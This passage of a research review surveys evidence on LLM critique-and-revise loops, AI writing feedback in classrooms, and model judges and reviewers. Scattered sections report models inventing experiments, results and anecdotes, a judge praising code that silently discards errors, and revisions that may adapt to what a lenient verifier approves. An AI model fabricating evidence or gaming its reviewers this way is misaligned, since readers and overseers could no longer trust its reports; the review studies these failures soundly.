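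| Loop | Five open-ended tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 | One open-ended task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three tasks with length limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then revise | 22.4 | 31 | 12.0 |
| "Improve this document" | 12.2 | 30 | 27.0 |
| Minimal improvements | 17.6 | 14 | 27.3 |

On the open-ended tasks, critique helped the older model, but with the newer one it made almost no difference compared with a plain request to improve. On the tasks with length limits, critique did much worse than either loop without it. For example, the critique loop produced 932 words for a startup pitch limited to 500. Each round of criticism gave the model reasons to add material, and nothing in the loop made it cut any.

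The reversal fits the prediction that critique does more harm when space is scarce, but the experiment has gaps. The critique wasn't limited to one quality, and no people judged the writing. The rankings also left out the first drafts, so they show which loop did better but not whether either made the document worse. SHL0MS did make that comparison with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and the standard loops left the documents worse than a single attempt.

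## Evidence from classrooms, conferences and working systems

In most of the experiments so far, a model did the revising. In a classroom, software can review a draft while the student who wrote it revises, so the reviser usually knows what the text should say. The software is often a narrow reviewer. *Generative artificial intelligence for automated writing evaluation*, a systematic review, reports that generative AI does consistently well on grammar, spelling and vocabulary but is less reliable on argument, creativity and critical thinking. Teachers also care about how well the student will write next time without help, which no review of a single draft can detect.

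### Content after automated feedback

The broadest evidence shows no fall in the quality of students' content after automated feedback. A fall would be expected if comments on grammar drew students' effort away from their ideas, much as creative thinking suffers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the teacher. The evidence comes from *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, in which Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026) combined 33 studies from secondary schools and universities, with tools ranging from grammar checkers to generative AI. They separated surface qualities, such as grammar and spelling, from deep ones, such as structure, content and coherence. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

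| Quality | Soon after the feedback | At a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | +0.31 | -0.02 |
| Deep | +0.31 | +0.54 |

The deep qualities initially improved as much as the surface ones, but only the improvement in the deep qualities lasted. The rise from 0.31 to 0.54 doesn't necessarily mean that students kept getting better, because the two columns may draw on different studies.

These averages also combine results for grammar checkers with results for chatbots that can comment on content. Scherer and colleagues found no significant difference between types of tool, which is mildly reassuring about the narrower tools.

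Individual trials have found results in the same direction, but most tested broad feedback. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Zhang with 259 university students, in which AI feedback had particularly strong effects on organisation and content.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students in an economics course. Teaching assistants commented on every draft. For half of the students, a language model also suggested comments, which the assistants could use, edit or ignore, and the two groups swapped for the second assignment. For each item in the instructors' rubric, the model found the relevant sentences, assessed whether the essay met the item and drafted a comment. For example, when a student analysed a shift in taste towards oat milk but ignored the market for almond milk,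 the model drafted a question about how the two products were related.

The revisions were half a standard deviation better when the assistants had these suggestions, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 70th. The rubric covered economic knowledge but not prose, so this reviewer was narrow in the opposite way to a grammar checker, and the grades can't show whether the essays became clearer or clumsier. Because the assistants could discard bad suggestions, the trial also doesn't show how the model's unfiltered comments would have affected the essays.

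Students can filter comments too. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students rejected more than 40% of an AI's comments on their academic writing but fewer than 20% of their instructors', without knowing which were which. Students also have information that an author model lacks. If a reviewer asks for a personal anecdote, a student can supply a real one, whereas GPT-4 invented a friend called Lisa in Pan and colleagues' essay loop. Both advantages make classroom results a poor guide to loops in which a model revises the text.

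Another trial shows how much students can improve without individual comments. Lo, Wong and Chan (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on essay revisions and student engagement*, had first-year students in Hong Kong write a short argumentative essay and revise it in the same class. One group received ChatGPT's comments on their own essays, and the other received general guidance from a teacher. Instructors marked both versions. Scores rose by 8.3 marks with ChatGPT's comments and by a little under 5 with the general guidance, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on individual feedback. These students improved their essays by revising with only general advice, whereas models that rewrite without critique often make the text worse.

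The marks combined language, organisation and content, so a rise in the total could hide a fall in one of them. It is also unclear how many students the tests covered. Lo and colleagues describe 1,102 students, but their tests have 230 degrees of freedom, which would fit a sample of about 232.

### Later writing without help

Better revisions don't reliably lead to better writing afterwards. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 trial by Jennifer Meyer in which about 450 German high school students drafted and revised an essay in English. Students who received AI feedback wrote stronger revisions than those who received none, but they did no better on a second essay about a new topic. The groups in Lu and colleagues' trial also did not differ in their scores on a test after the revision. Scherer and colleagues report that little of the learning transferred to new writing tasks.

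*Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) measured both outcomes in a larger experiment with 1,176 science students in 48 course sections at four universities. Ates randomly assigned each section to one of four kinds of feedback: comments from peers, comments directly from an AI, AI comments after self-assessment, or a combination of self-assessment, peer comments and AI comments. Students wrote and revised scientific arguments in three cycles, and later wrote one on a new problem without AI. The revision scores covered the quality of the claim, evidence, reasoning and treatment of limitations.

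| Feedback | Gain from draft to revision | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI directly | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| AI after self-assessment | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, peers and AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Content improved in all four groups. Students who received AI feedback directly made better revisions than those who received peer feedback, but scored slightly lower when they later worked alone. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The two groups that assessed their own work first did better on both measures, perhaps because they had to decide what was wrong before reading the AI's feedback. Ates acknowledges that the extra time and effort this took could also explain some of their advantage.

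The experiment had no group that revised without feedback, so it can't show how much the students would have improved through practice. Its finding about later work also matters less for an ordinary review loop, because that loop doesn't change the author model.

### Ten rounds of review on 984 papers

Scientific papers allow a larger test, because conferences have already collected human reviews of thousands of them. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 papers submitted to a 2025 computational linguistics conference, which had rejected about a third of them. In each of ten rounds, a model reviewed each paper and a model then revised it in response. Every revision replaced the previous version. Hatzel and colleagues used Qwen-3.6-35B, an open model, and tried three sets of editing instructions. They also had the model review each unedited paper ten times to measure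 how much its scores varied by chance.

| Permitted edits | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| No explicit limit | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Anything that might help, including fabrication | 28% | 36% | 36% |

More than half of the unedited papers received a different score at the last review than at the first. Scores rose for 36% of papers with cosmetic edits, but they also rose for 27% of papers with no edits, so the 36% figure alone overstates the effect of editing. Cosmetic edits did improve scores on average, but only by about 0.2 standard deviations.

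The gain in scores from cosmetic edits was larger for papers the conference had rejected. The edits raised the scores of 42% of these papers and lowered 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of accepted papers. Chance doesn't explain this, because the unedited rejected papers showed no upward trend. The pattern resembles drift towards a default, which helps weak drafts most, though rejected papers may have had more problems that were easy to fix.

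Hatzel and colleagues had no people review the revisions, so nobody knows whether the higher-scoring papers were better. The study did not measure soundness, originality or anything else the model missed. The edits mostly clarified or reorganised the text, which could help a human reader but could also blur a technical distinction that a specialist would want to keep.

Hatzel and colleagues compared several models' reviews with human ones. Even the best model's reviews included only 41% to 44% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed. The models' scores were also further from the human average than a constant guess of 2.5 out of 5 would have been.

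In the last row of the table, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, and it responded almost entirely by describing experiments, comparisons or other tests that nobody had run. This certainly made the papers less truthful, in a way that a reviewer who sees only the paper can't detect. Even so, average scores rose less than with cosmetic edits. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions may have contradicted other parts of the paper and that the model's own safeguards may have prevented bolder inventions. Because the prompt invited dishonesty, this result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary loop would invent results.

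The experiment also lacks a loop that polishes papers without reading a review, so some or all of the improvement under cosmetic edits could have come from the polishing rather than the reviewer's comments. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI reviewers' scores can rise while the science stays the same.

### Revised papers that people preferred

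In another experiment, people did compare originals with revisions, and they usually preferred the revisions. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search for a scoring rubric that predicted how often other researchers would cite a paper, then used that rubric to review and revise papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences. The search ran for up to 120 steps and kept building on the highest-scoring version, so it put much more selection pressure on the papers than ten rounds of revision that accept every change.

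Researchers and engineers with experience in machine learning then read 364 pairs of papers without knowing which version the system had revised. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs, or 79%, and all three preferred it in 174. Only 12 revisions got no votes. (The paper's confidence interval, 70.1% to 79.0%, doesn't fit these counts, which imply a range of roughly 74% to 83%.)

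This is good evidence that a loop can optimize for a narrow target, predicted citations, and still produce papers that people outside the loop consider better. The system had some protection against damage from rewriting. Zhao and colleagues had the model make local edits instead of writing out the whole paper, because they had found that it otherwise tended to shorten papers drastically. They also told it not to change any results and blocked edits to tables.

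The readers' preference doesn't show that the model left the science intact. Zhao and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it did, since the model could have changed a description of the method so that it no longer matched the original experiment. A reader comparing two long papers might prefer the smoother version without noticing the change. The original researchers would be more likely to notice, and a useful follow-up would ask them to list every altered claim. The readers also gave only one overall judgement, so they could have preferred a paper for its clarity even if it had become less precise.

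Zhao and colleagues tested a version of the system without the rubric, telling the model only to increase the paper's potential impact. The predicted score of borderline papers rose by 1.24 points, compared with 3.33 for the full system. But those scores came from the same rubric that guided the full system, and the human readers didn't compare the two versions. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the readers' preference came from the rubric and how much from general polishing.

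### Human referees

Journals and conferences ran review loops long before language models existed, with human referees who can judge the science as well as the writing. Glenn Ellison's 2002 model of academic journals explains how even these loops could draw effort away from ideas. It divides a paper's quality into q, the importance of its main ideas, and r, everything else, such as extensions, checks on the results and clear exposition. Authors settle on an idea early, so by the time a referee asks for changes, they can improve only r.

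Referees in the model learn their field's standards partly from how journals treat their own papers. Because they slightly overrate those papers, they conclude that the standards are tougher than they are and demand more from other authors. Revision mainly improves r, so the field gradually gives r more weight, and authors spend less of their time on new ideas.

In this model, main ideas get worse in the papers authors write after learning what referees reward, not during the review of any one paper. Training an author model on a reviewer's scores could produce this effect, but a review loop that leaves the author model fixed can't. The peer-review model explains a trend towards longer papers and heavier revision, but it doesn't establish that review made ideas worse in any real field.

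Comparisons of manuscripts before and after review are more encouraging. In 1994, Steven Goodman and colleagues published a study of 111 papers at the medical journal *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Outside experts rated 34 aspects of each paper, as submitted and after peer review and editing. Thirty-three of the 34 improved, although the average improvement was modest. Some of the largest gains were in how papers discussed their limitations and how far they generalised their findings, which are qualities a grammar checker does not assess. These results fit the idea that a broad reviewer can improve many qualities at once.

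Such studies can't separate the referees' comments from the editors' work or from improvements the authors would have made anyway. A control group would need authors to revise for the same length of time without seeing the reviews, which few journals would want to impose. The studies also measure only how well a paper reports its research.

Human referees are also inconsistent. Hatzel and colleagues describe an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers, and one rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. An AI reviewer may catch things that people miss. Baumann and colleagues report that participants in a survey at the AAAI 2026 conference preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues. An author model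 that gives every comment equal weight would then spend much of its revision on those issues.

### Judges in a production system

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports similar problems from several months of running automated loops on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. One judge model, which rated code on a five-point scale, overrated tidy code. A service with conventional names and a clean structure repeatedly reserved memory without releasing it, which would crash it under sustained use. The judge scored its robustness at 4, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords for a live system and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised its error handling as defensive.

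In the second case, the judge was given all the information it needed. It identified the code that discarded errors but wrongly labeled it a safety feature. A judge in the contract work made a related mistake when it marked an agent's answer as a failure for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal.

Rewriting the code judge's instructions didn't help. Its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 46% of the 54 code directories at the start, and for 43% to 46% over four rewrites. Requiring the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score raised this to 52%, only three directories more than at the start. A model calibrated on human ratings supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so most of the comparison is between one model and another.

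These ratings show what a reviewer would miss, as does METR's finding that maintainers would reject many passing patches, but nobody sent the code back to an author model for revision. An author model revising code for this judge could plausibly be rewarded for adding an empty block that hides errors, an edit one model made in Chen and colleagues' code experiment.

In Wahi's prompt-improvement loop, one model drafts a change to a prompt, and another, called the Teacher, accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the first model can revise the change with the Teacher's earlier objections in view, up to a limit of three attempts. Wahi points out that each objection reveals more about what this Teacher will accept. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better suited to the Teacher. Wahi presents this as a risk of the design and didn't measure how often it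 happens.

The records show that the Teacher's approval was unreliable. The Teacher reads the proposed change but can't see how the new prompt will perform. In about fifty rounds of improvement across ten sets of test cases, six changes that the Teacher had approved lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system reran the cases after every change and undid these six.

The loop also worked well in the largest run. The Teacher approved the first draft, and the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases available to the loop and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain was only two more passing cases, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement, but it gives no sign of harm.

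The six failures don't show that retrying caused the problem, because the Teacher could have approved some of those changes on the first attempt. Comparing failure rates by attempt would help, though later attempts may involve harder problems. A better control would run the same loop twice on each problem, once showing the earlier objections and once giving only the instruction to try again. If retries converge on what the Teacher approves, changes approved in the first version should fail the test cases more often than those approved in the second.

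## Experiments that change the loop to prevent losses

Wahi's system undid six harmful changes because it reran the test cases after every change. An essay or a report usually has no such test, so researchers have tried other safeguards, such as stopping sooner, making each revision compete with the current draft, restricting edits and adding reviewers. The results also give evidence about what causes the losses. For example, if a program lets the author model change only the sentences that a comment names, any loss that persists must come from the edits to those sentences.

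### Stopping before revision does more harm than good

The simplest way to decide when to stop a loop is to measure how much the text still changes. Wu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 polish abstracts until they settled, suggest ending a loop once the changes stay below a small threshold for several rounds. This reduces the number of model calls, but a text can also settle after it has lost something. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a stricter rule that ends the loop only once an answer has stopped changing and its automatic quality score has stopped improving. This rule was counter-productive in tests on a question-answering benchmark.

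A different group, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derived a stopping rule from the rates of repair and damage. Let b be the probability that the current answer is right, α the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. The expected gain from one more round is

```
gain  =  (1 - b)·α  -  b·β
```

Another round brings no gain when b, the chance that the current answer is right, equals α/(α + β), and the loop should stop above that level. The level was about 95% in one setting and 29% in another. An answer with a 70% chance of being right should therefore get another round in the first setting but not in the second, and no fixed number of rounds would suit both.

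They tested the rule mostly on school mathematics problems, with small open models that made up to five revisions. A verifier model voted eight times on whether each version was right. In most settings, the researchers deliberately used a mismatched prompt that made revision harmful. They also tested a simpler safeguard, which keeps the current answer unless a revision gets at least five more votes. The table shows the share of final answers that were right.

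| Setting | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stopping rule | Five-vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, suitable prompt | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen-3B, mismatched prompt | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen-7B, mismatched prompt | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, mismatched prompt | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Under the mismatched prompt, the safeguards helped mainly by keeping the first answer. With Llama, the verifier approved right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so the stopping rule failed, while the vote margin still protected the first answer. When revision worked, the vote margin lost about half of the improvement that five rounds would have brought. It also takes eight verifier calls per version. The stopping rule lost less of the improvement, but it needs calibration on up to 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after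 revision.

The revisions themselves caused most of the damage. When Wu and colleagues used a much better verifier but still forced five revisions, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 9.7%. They also warn that a verifier's approval rate can rise while accuracy falls. In their model, approval and accuracy move together if the verifier is better than chance and its error rates stay constant. For approval to rise while accuracy falls, the verifier has to become more lenient as the text changes, which could happen if revisions adapt to what it approves.

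Reference answers and tests outside the loop measured correctness, which the verifier was also judging, so the experiment did not directly test qualities the reviewer cannot see. The formula implies that if no comment ever leads to the repair of such a quality, α is zero for that quality and every further round is expected to lower it. A stopping rule calibrated on visible faults would continue the loop anyway. Early stopping also cannot separate a narrow reviewer's effect from rewriting damage, since a shorter loop reduces both.

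Some drafts need no revision. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), subject experts compared original answers with two refined versions. When they chose the original as best, they said 42% of the time that it needed no further improvement. When they chose the version refined with critiques, the figure was 52%, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The paper recommends refining only answers whose estimated quality is too low to use.

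### Invented faults in later reviews

Extra rounds can also make the reviews worse. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 30 texts from the Cross-Context Review experiment, which contained 150 planted errors. The baseline was one review of each text. The other conditions added a second review in a new session, with no revision in between, and the scores cover the findings of both reviews.

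| Reviews | Planted errors found per text | False complaints per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two, second reviewer saw the first one's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Two, second reviewer saw the questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two, second reviewer saw only the text | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second review added about nine false complaints for every new error it found, and on half of the texts it found no new errors. In one case, the first review found three real errors, and the second made seven new complaints, one of which was genuine. The others included speculation about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. In a pilot, some reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the text.

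Song attributes the false complaints to pressure, arguing that a reviewer that has to find something new will invent errors once the easy ones are gone. That doesn't explain the last row of the table, where the reviewer saw only the text. It didn't know about the first review, so it was under no extra pressure, yet this condition produced the most false complaints. A simpler explanation is that every review produces several false complaints, so two reviews produce more than one review does.

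The scoring also exaggerates the difference because it penalises a second review for finding the same error again. Without that penalty, one review still does better, with an F1 of about 0.41 estimated from the averages, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the two-review conditions in which the reviewer saw only the text or the full exchange.

In a review loop, an author model that acted on the false complaints would rewrite passages that were fine. The problem should get worse after a good revision, because fewer real errors remain but the reviewer may invent as many as before. The experiment measured only the reviews, though, so it doesn't show how much damage an author model would do by following them.

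Requiring reviewers to agree can filter out some invented faults. When Song kept only complaints that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews, F1 was 0.393, slightly higher than with a single review, but this took three times as many calls. The filter also discards any real fault that only one reviewer notices. Allowing the reviewer to report no faults takes fewer calls, but a reviewer can overuse that option, as ChatGPT did with its mathematics answers in the Self-Refine experiments.

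### Making revisions compete with the draft

A loop can also run for many rounds but accept only revisions that beat the current version. SHL0MS designed Autoreason, published in April 2026, to work this way. In each pass, a critic lists problems with the draft and an author model revises it. Another model then combines the draft and the revision without knowing which is which. Three judges rank all three versions, and the draft wins ties. The loop ends when the same draft wins twice in a row. Every role runs in a fresh session, so the judges don't see the critique.

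Seven model judges ranked the results alongside those of SHL0MS's ordinary 15-round loops, which accepted every revision. Scores are comparable only within a row. The maximum score is 42 for Haiku 3.5 and 35 for the others.

| Author model and tasks | Autoreason | Critique, then revise | Minimal improvements | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, three tasks | 42.0 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 33.7 |
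| Claude Sonnet 4, five open-ended tasks | 27.8 | 22.4 | 17.6 | not ranked |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one open-ended task | 7 | 31 | 14 | not ranked |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three tasks with length limits | 29.0 | 12.0 | 27.3 | not ranked |

With Haiku 3.5, all seven judges ranked Autoreason first on every task. The ordinary loops had deleted much of the content. The critique loop, for instance, cut a policy memo from 331 words to 137, while Autoreason's version grew to 407. Much of the damage seems to have come from accepting every revision, not just from Haiku's poor judgement. When Haiku also served as the judge inside Autoreason, the result still beat a single attempt, by 20.7 points to 18.3 out of 28, while the critique loop scored 8.0.

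Autoreason differs from the critique loop in other ways, including the combined version and the larger number of calls. A cleaner test would add only the option of keeping the previous draft. One trial came close to this by removing the combined version. The draft beat the revision in both of the first two passes, and the loop stopped. An ordinary loop would have accepted both revisions.

Letting judges keep the current draft helps only if they do so. On the open-ended task with Sonnet 4.6, the current draft won just 6 of 50 passes, and Autoreason finished last. Requiring revisions to win by at least two points made the loop stop after 15 passes but barely improved its ranking. Even with Sonnet 4, approval by the judges inside the loop didn't guarantee a better draft. On one task, they approved the changes made between passes 15 and 25, but judges who compared the two versions preferred the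 earlier one by six votes to one.

Autoreason makes about six calls per pass and typically 60 to 150 per task, while most ordinary loops made about 15. To match Autoreason's number of calls, SHL0MS ran the critique loop for 90 rounds on one task. The 90-round version scored 11 points out of 21, compared with 16 for the 15-round version and 15 for Autoreason. In the main comparison on the same task, Autoreason scored the maximum of 35 and the critique loop scored 13, so the ranking seems to depend heavily on the run or on which documents the judges compare.

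No people rated the writing, and the final judges came from the same family of models as the judges inside the loop, so they could have missed the same qualities. SHL0MS did use hidden tests for code, but that version replaced the competition between drafts with a step for analysing the problem, followed by four revisions. The hidden tests give a small example of a quality the loop could not see that stayed level with the baseline. With Haiku 4.5, the method passed the visible tests on 75% of problems and the single-pass baseline passed them on 71%, but both passed the hidden tests on 60%.

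### Limiting what an edit can touch

Telling a model to make only small changes doesn't ensure that it will. SHL0MS told Haiku 3.5 to make minimal improvements and preserve what worked, but over 15 rounds the model cut a strategy document from 205 words to 78. Abdulhai and colleagues saw the same problem when they asked models for minimal edits to student essays.

Asking for only minimal improvements did have some value. When SHL0MS truncated all the documents for one task to at most 1,465 words, seven judges preferred the minimal-improvement version to Autoreason's by six to one. They had preferred Autoreason's version to those of each of the other three loops by seven to none. However, truncation may have removed the endings of the longer documents, which would favour the shorter minimal-improvement version.

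A program can limit what a revision changes. In the car essay, the author model could return a replacement for each of the three grammar errors, and the program could insert them and leave every other character alone. The furniture idea would then survive as long as no error fell inside it. For larger revisions, a program can reject any version that loses protected content, such as a list of figures or the semantic anchors that Chen and colleagues used for code. This check protects only what someone has identified in advance, and it leaves some requested revisions undone, as happened in Chen and colleagues' system.

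An enforced limit would also help show what causes a loss. Readers could score originality after the same grammar reviewer has run with and without the limit. Losses that disappear under the limit came from rewriting text outside the flagged passages, while those that remain, such as the loss of a joke that depended on a sentence fragment, came from edits to the flagged passages. Zhao and colleagues restricted their system to local edits of scientific papers, but their readers didn't compare the results with unrestricted rewrites. A strict limit also prevents useful changes, such as restructuring an essay that needs it.

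### Revising for one criterion at a time

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried to make criticism more precise instead of restricting the edits. They trained one small model to write a checklist for each question and answer, with about eight criteria covering correctness, clarity and consistency. A second model scores the answer on one criterion, explains the score, suggests a specific change and rewrites the answer. Going through a whole checklist would take about nine model calls.

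The rewriting improved 73.2% of answers, left the scores of 20.1% unchanged and made 6.7% worse. Before this training, the underlying model made 10.8% of answers worse. A larger model without this training, Qwen2.5-32B, made only 4.3% of answers worse, so the training isn't the only way to get a low rate.

These figures leave out most of the possible harm. GPT-5 scored each rewritten answer on the same criterion that had guided the rewrite, so a revision that made the explanation clearer but introduced a calculation error could count as an improvement. Requiring each revision to meet several criteria at once would catch some of these cases. GPT-5 had also written the training examples, and no outside measure covered qualities missing from the checklist. Du and colleagues could score each rewritten answer on the other criteria in its checklist to see whether improving one quality had lowered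 another, but this would still miss qualities that aren't on the checklist.

Even a 6.7% risk of harm per rewrite could add up. If a loop made one rewrite for each of eight criteria, and the risks were independent, about 43% of runs would include at least one harmful rewrite. The experiment didn't test successive rewrites, though, and a later one might repair earlier damage.

### When a second reviewer adds coverage

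Adding a second reviewer can also catch losses, but only if it notices faults that the first one misses, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

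Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because accurate models agree often just by being right. In its simplest form, for questions with two options, the measure is

```
similarity  =  (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
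```

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to each option.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models that resembled them. A reviewer should therefore differ from the author model as well as from other reviewers.

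The error correlation ρ also shows how little a large panel can add. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the votes carry about as much information as those of

```
n / (1 + (n - 1)·ρ)
```

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%. On a second dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

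*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models. The judges had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
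| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so mixing them added the most independent information. But the three leading models alone gave the most accurate vote, because the small models were often wrong. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did best. Adding an independent judge therefore helps only if that judge is also reasonably accurate.

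In a vote, a judge who is the only one to notice a fault is outvoted, but in a review loop a single reviewer can report it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how many of the same 150 planted errors two reviewers found together. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, of which 35 were the same, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96. Two reviews by Claude, which also take two calls, found only 64.

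The gain may come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 texts where Song could compare the two setups, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A small Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing in a fresh session. Different models can also add different mistakes. In about 7% of their false complaints, outside models said that features or tools in the text didn't exist, perhaps because their training data didn't include them.

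To show that using different reviewer models matters, an experiment needs repeated reviews by one model for comparison. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) reports that two model families reviewing the same code each found faults the other missed. It notes that two runs of one model might also have found different faults, and that the two reviewers had different permissions and budgets.

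None of these studies of correlated errors measured how revision affected a quality the reviewer could not see. They used labelled answers or planted errors, which some reviewers can detect. If every available model is poor at recognising surprise in a story, a second model will probably also miss the loss of surprise, and a human reader would be more useful. For factual claims, giving the reviewer new information may help more than changing the model. When SHL0MS used Autoreason to write a paper about the method, the first draft included an invented experiment, false confidence intervals and two other false claims. A critic with access to the real data caught all four in the first pass.

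If adding a second reviewer prevents a loss, that doesn't show that the first reviewer's comments caused it. Rewriting alone may have caused the loss, and the second reviewer may have asked for repairs. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could measure the quality the first reviewer can't see, once after the first reviewer's revision and again after the second's, and compare the results with a loop that rewrites without critique.
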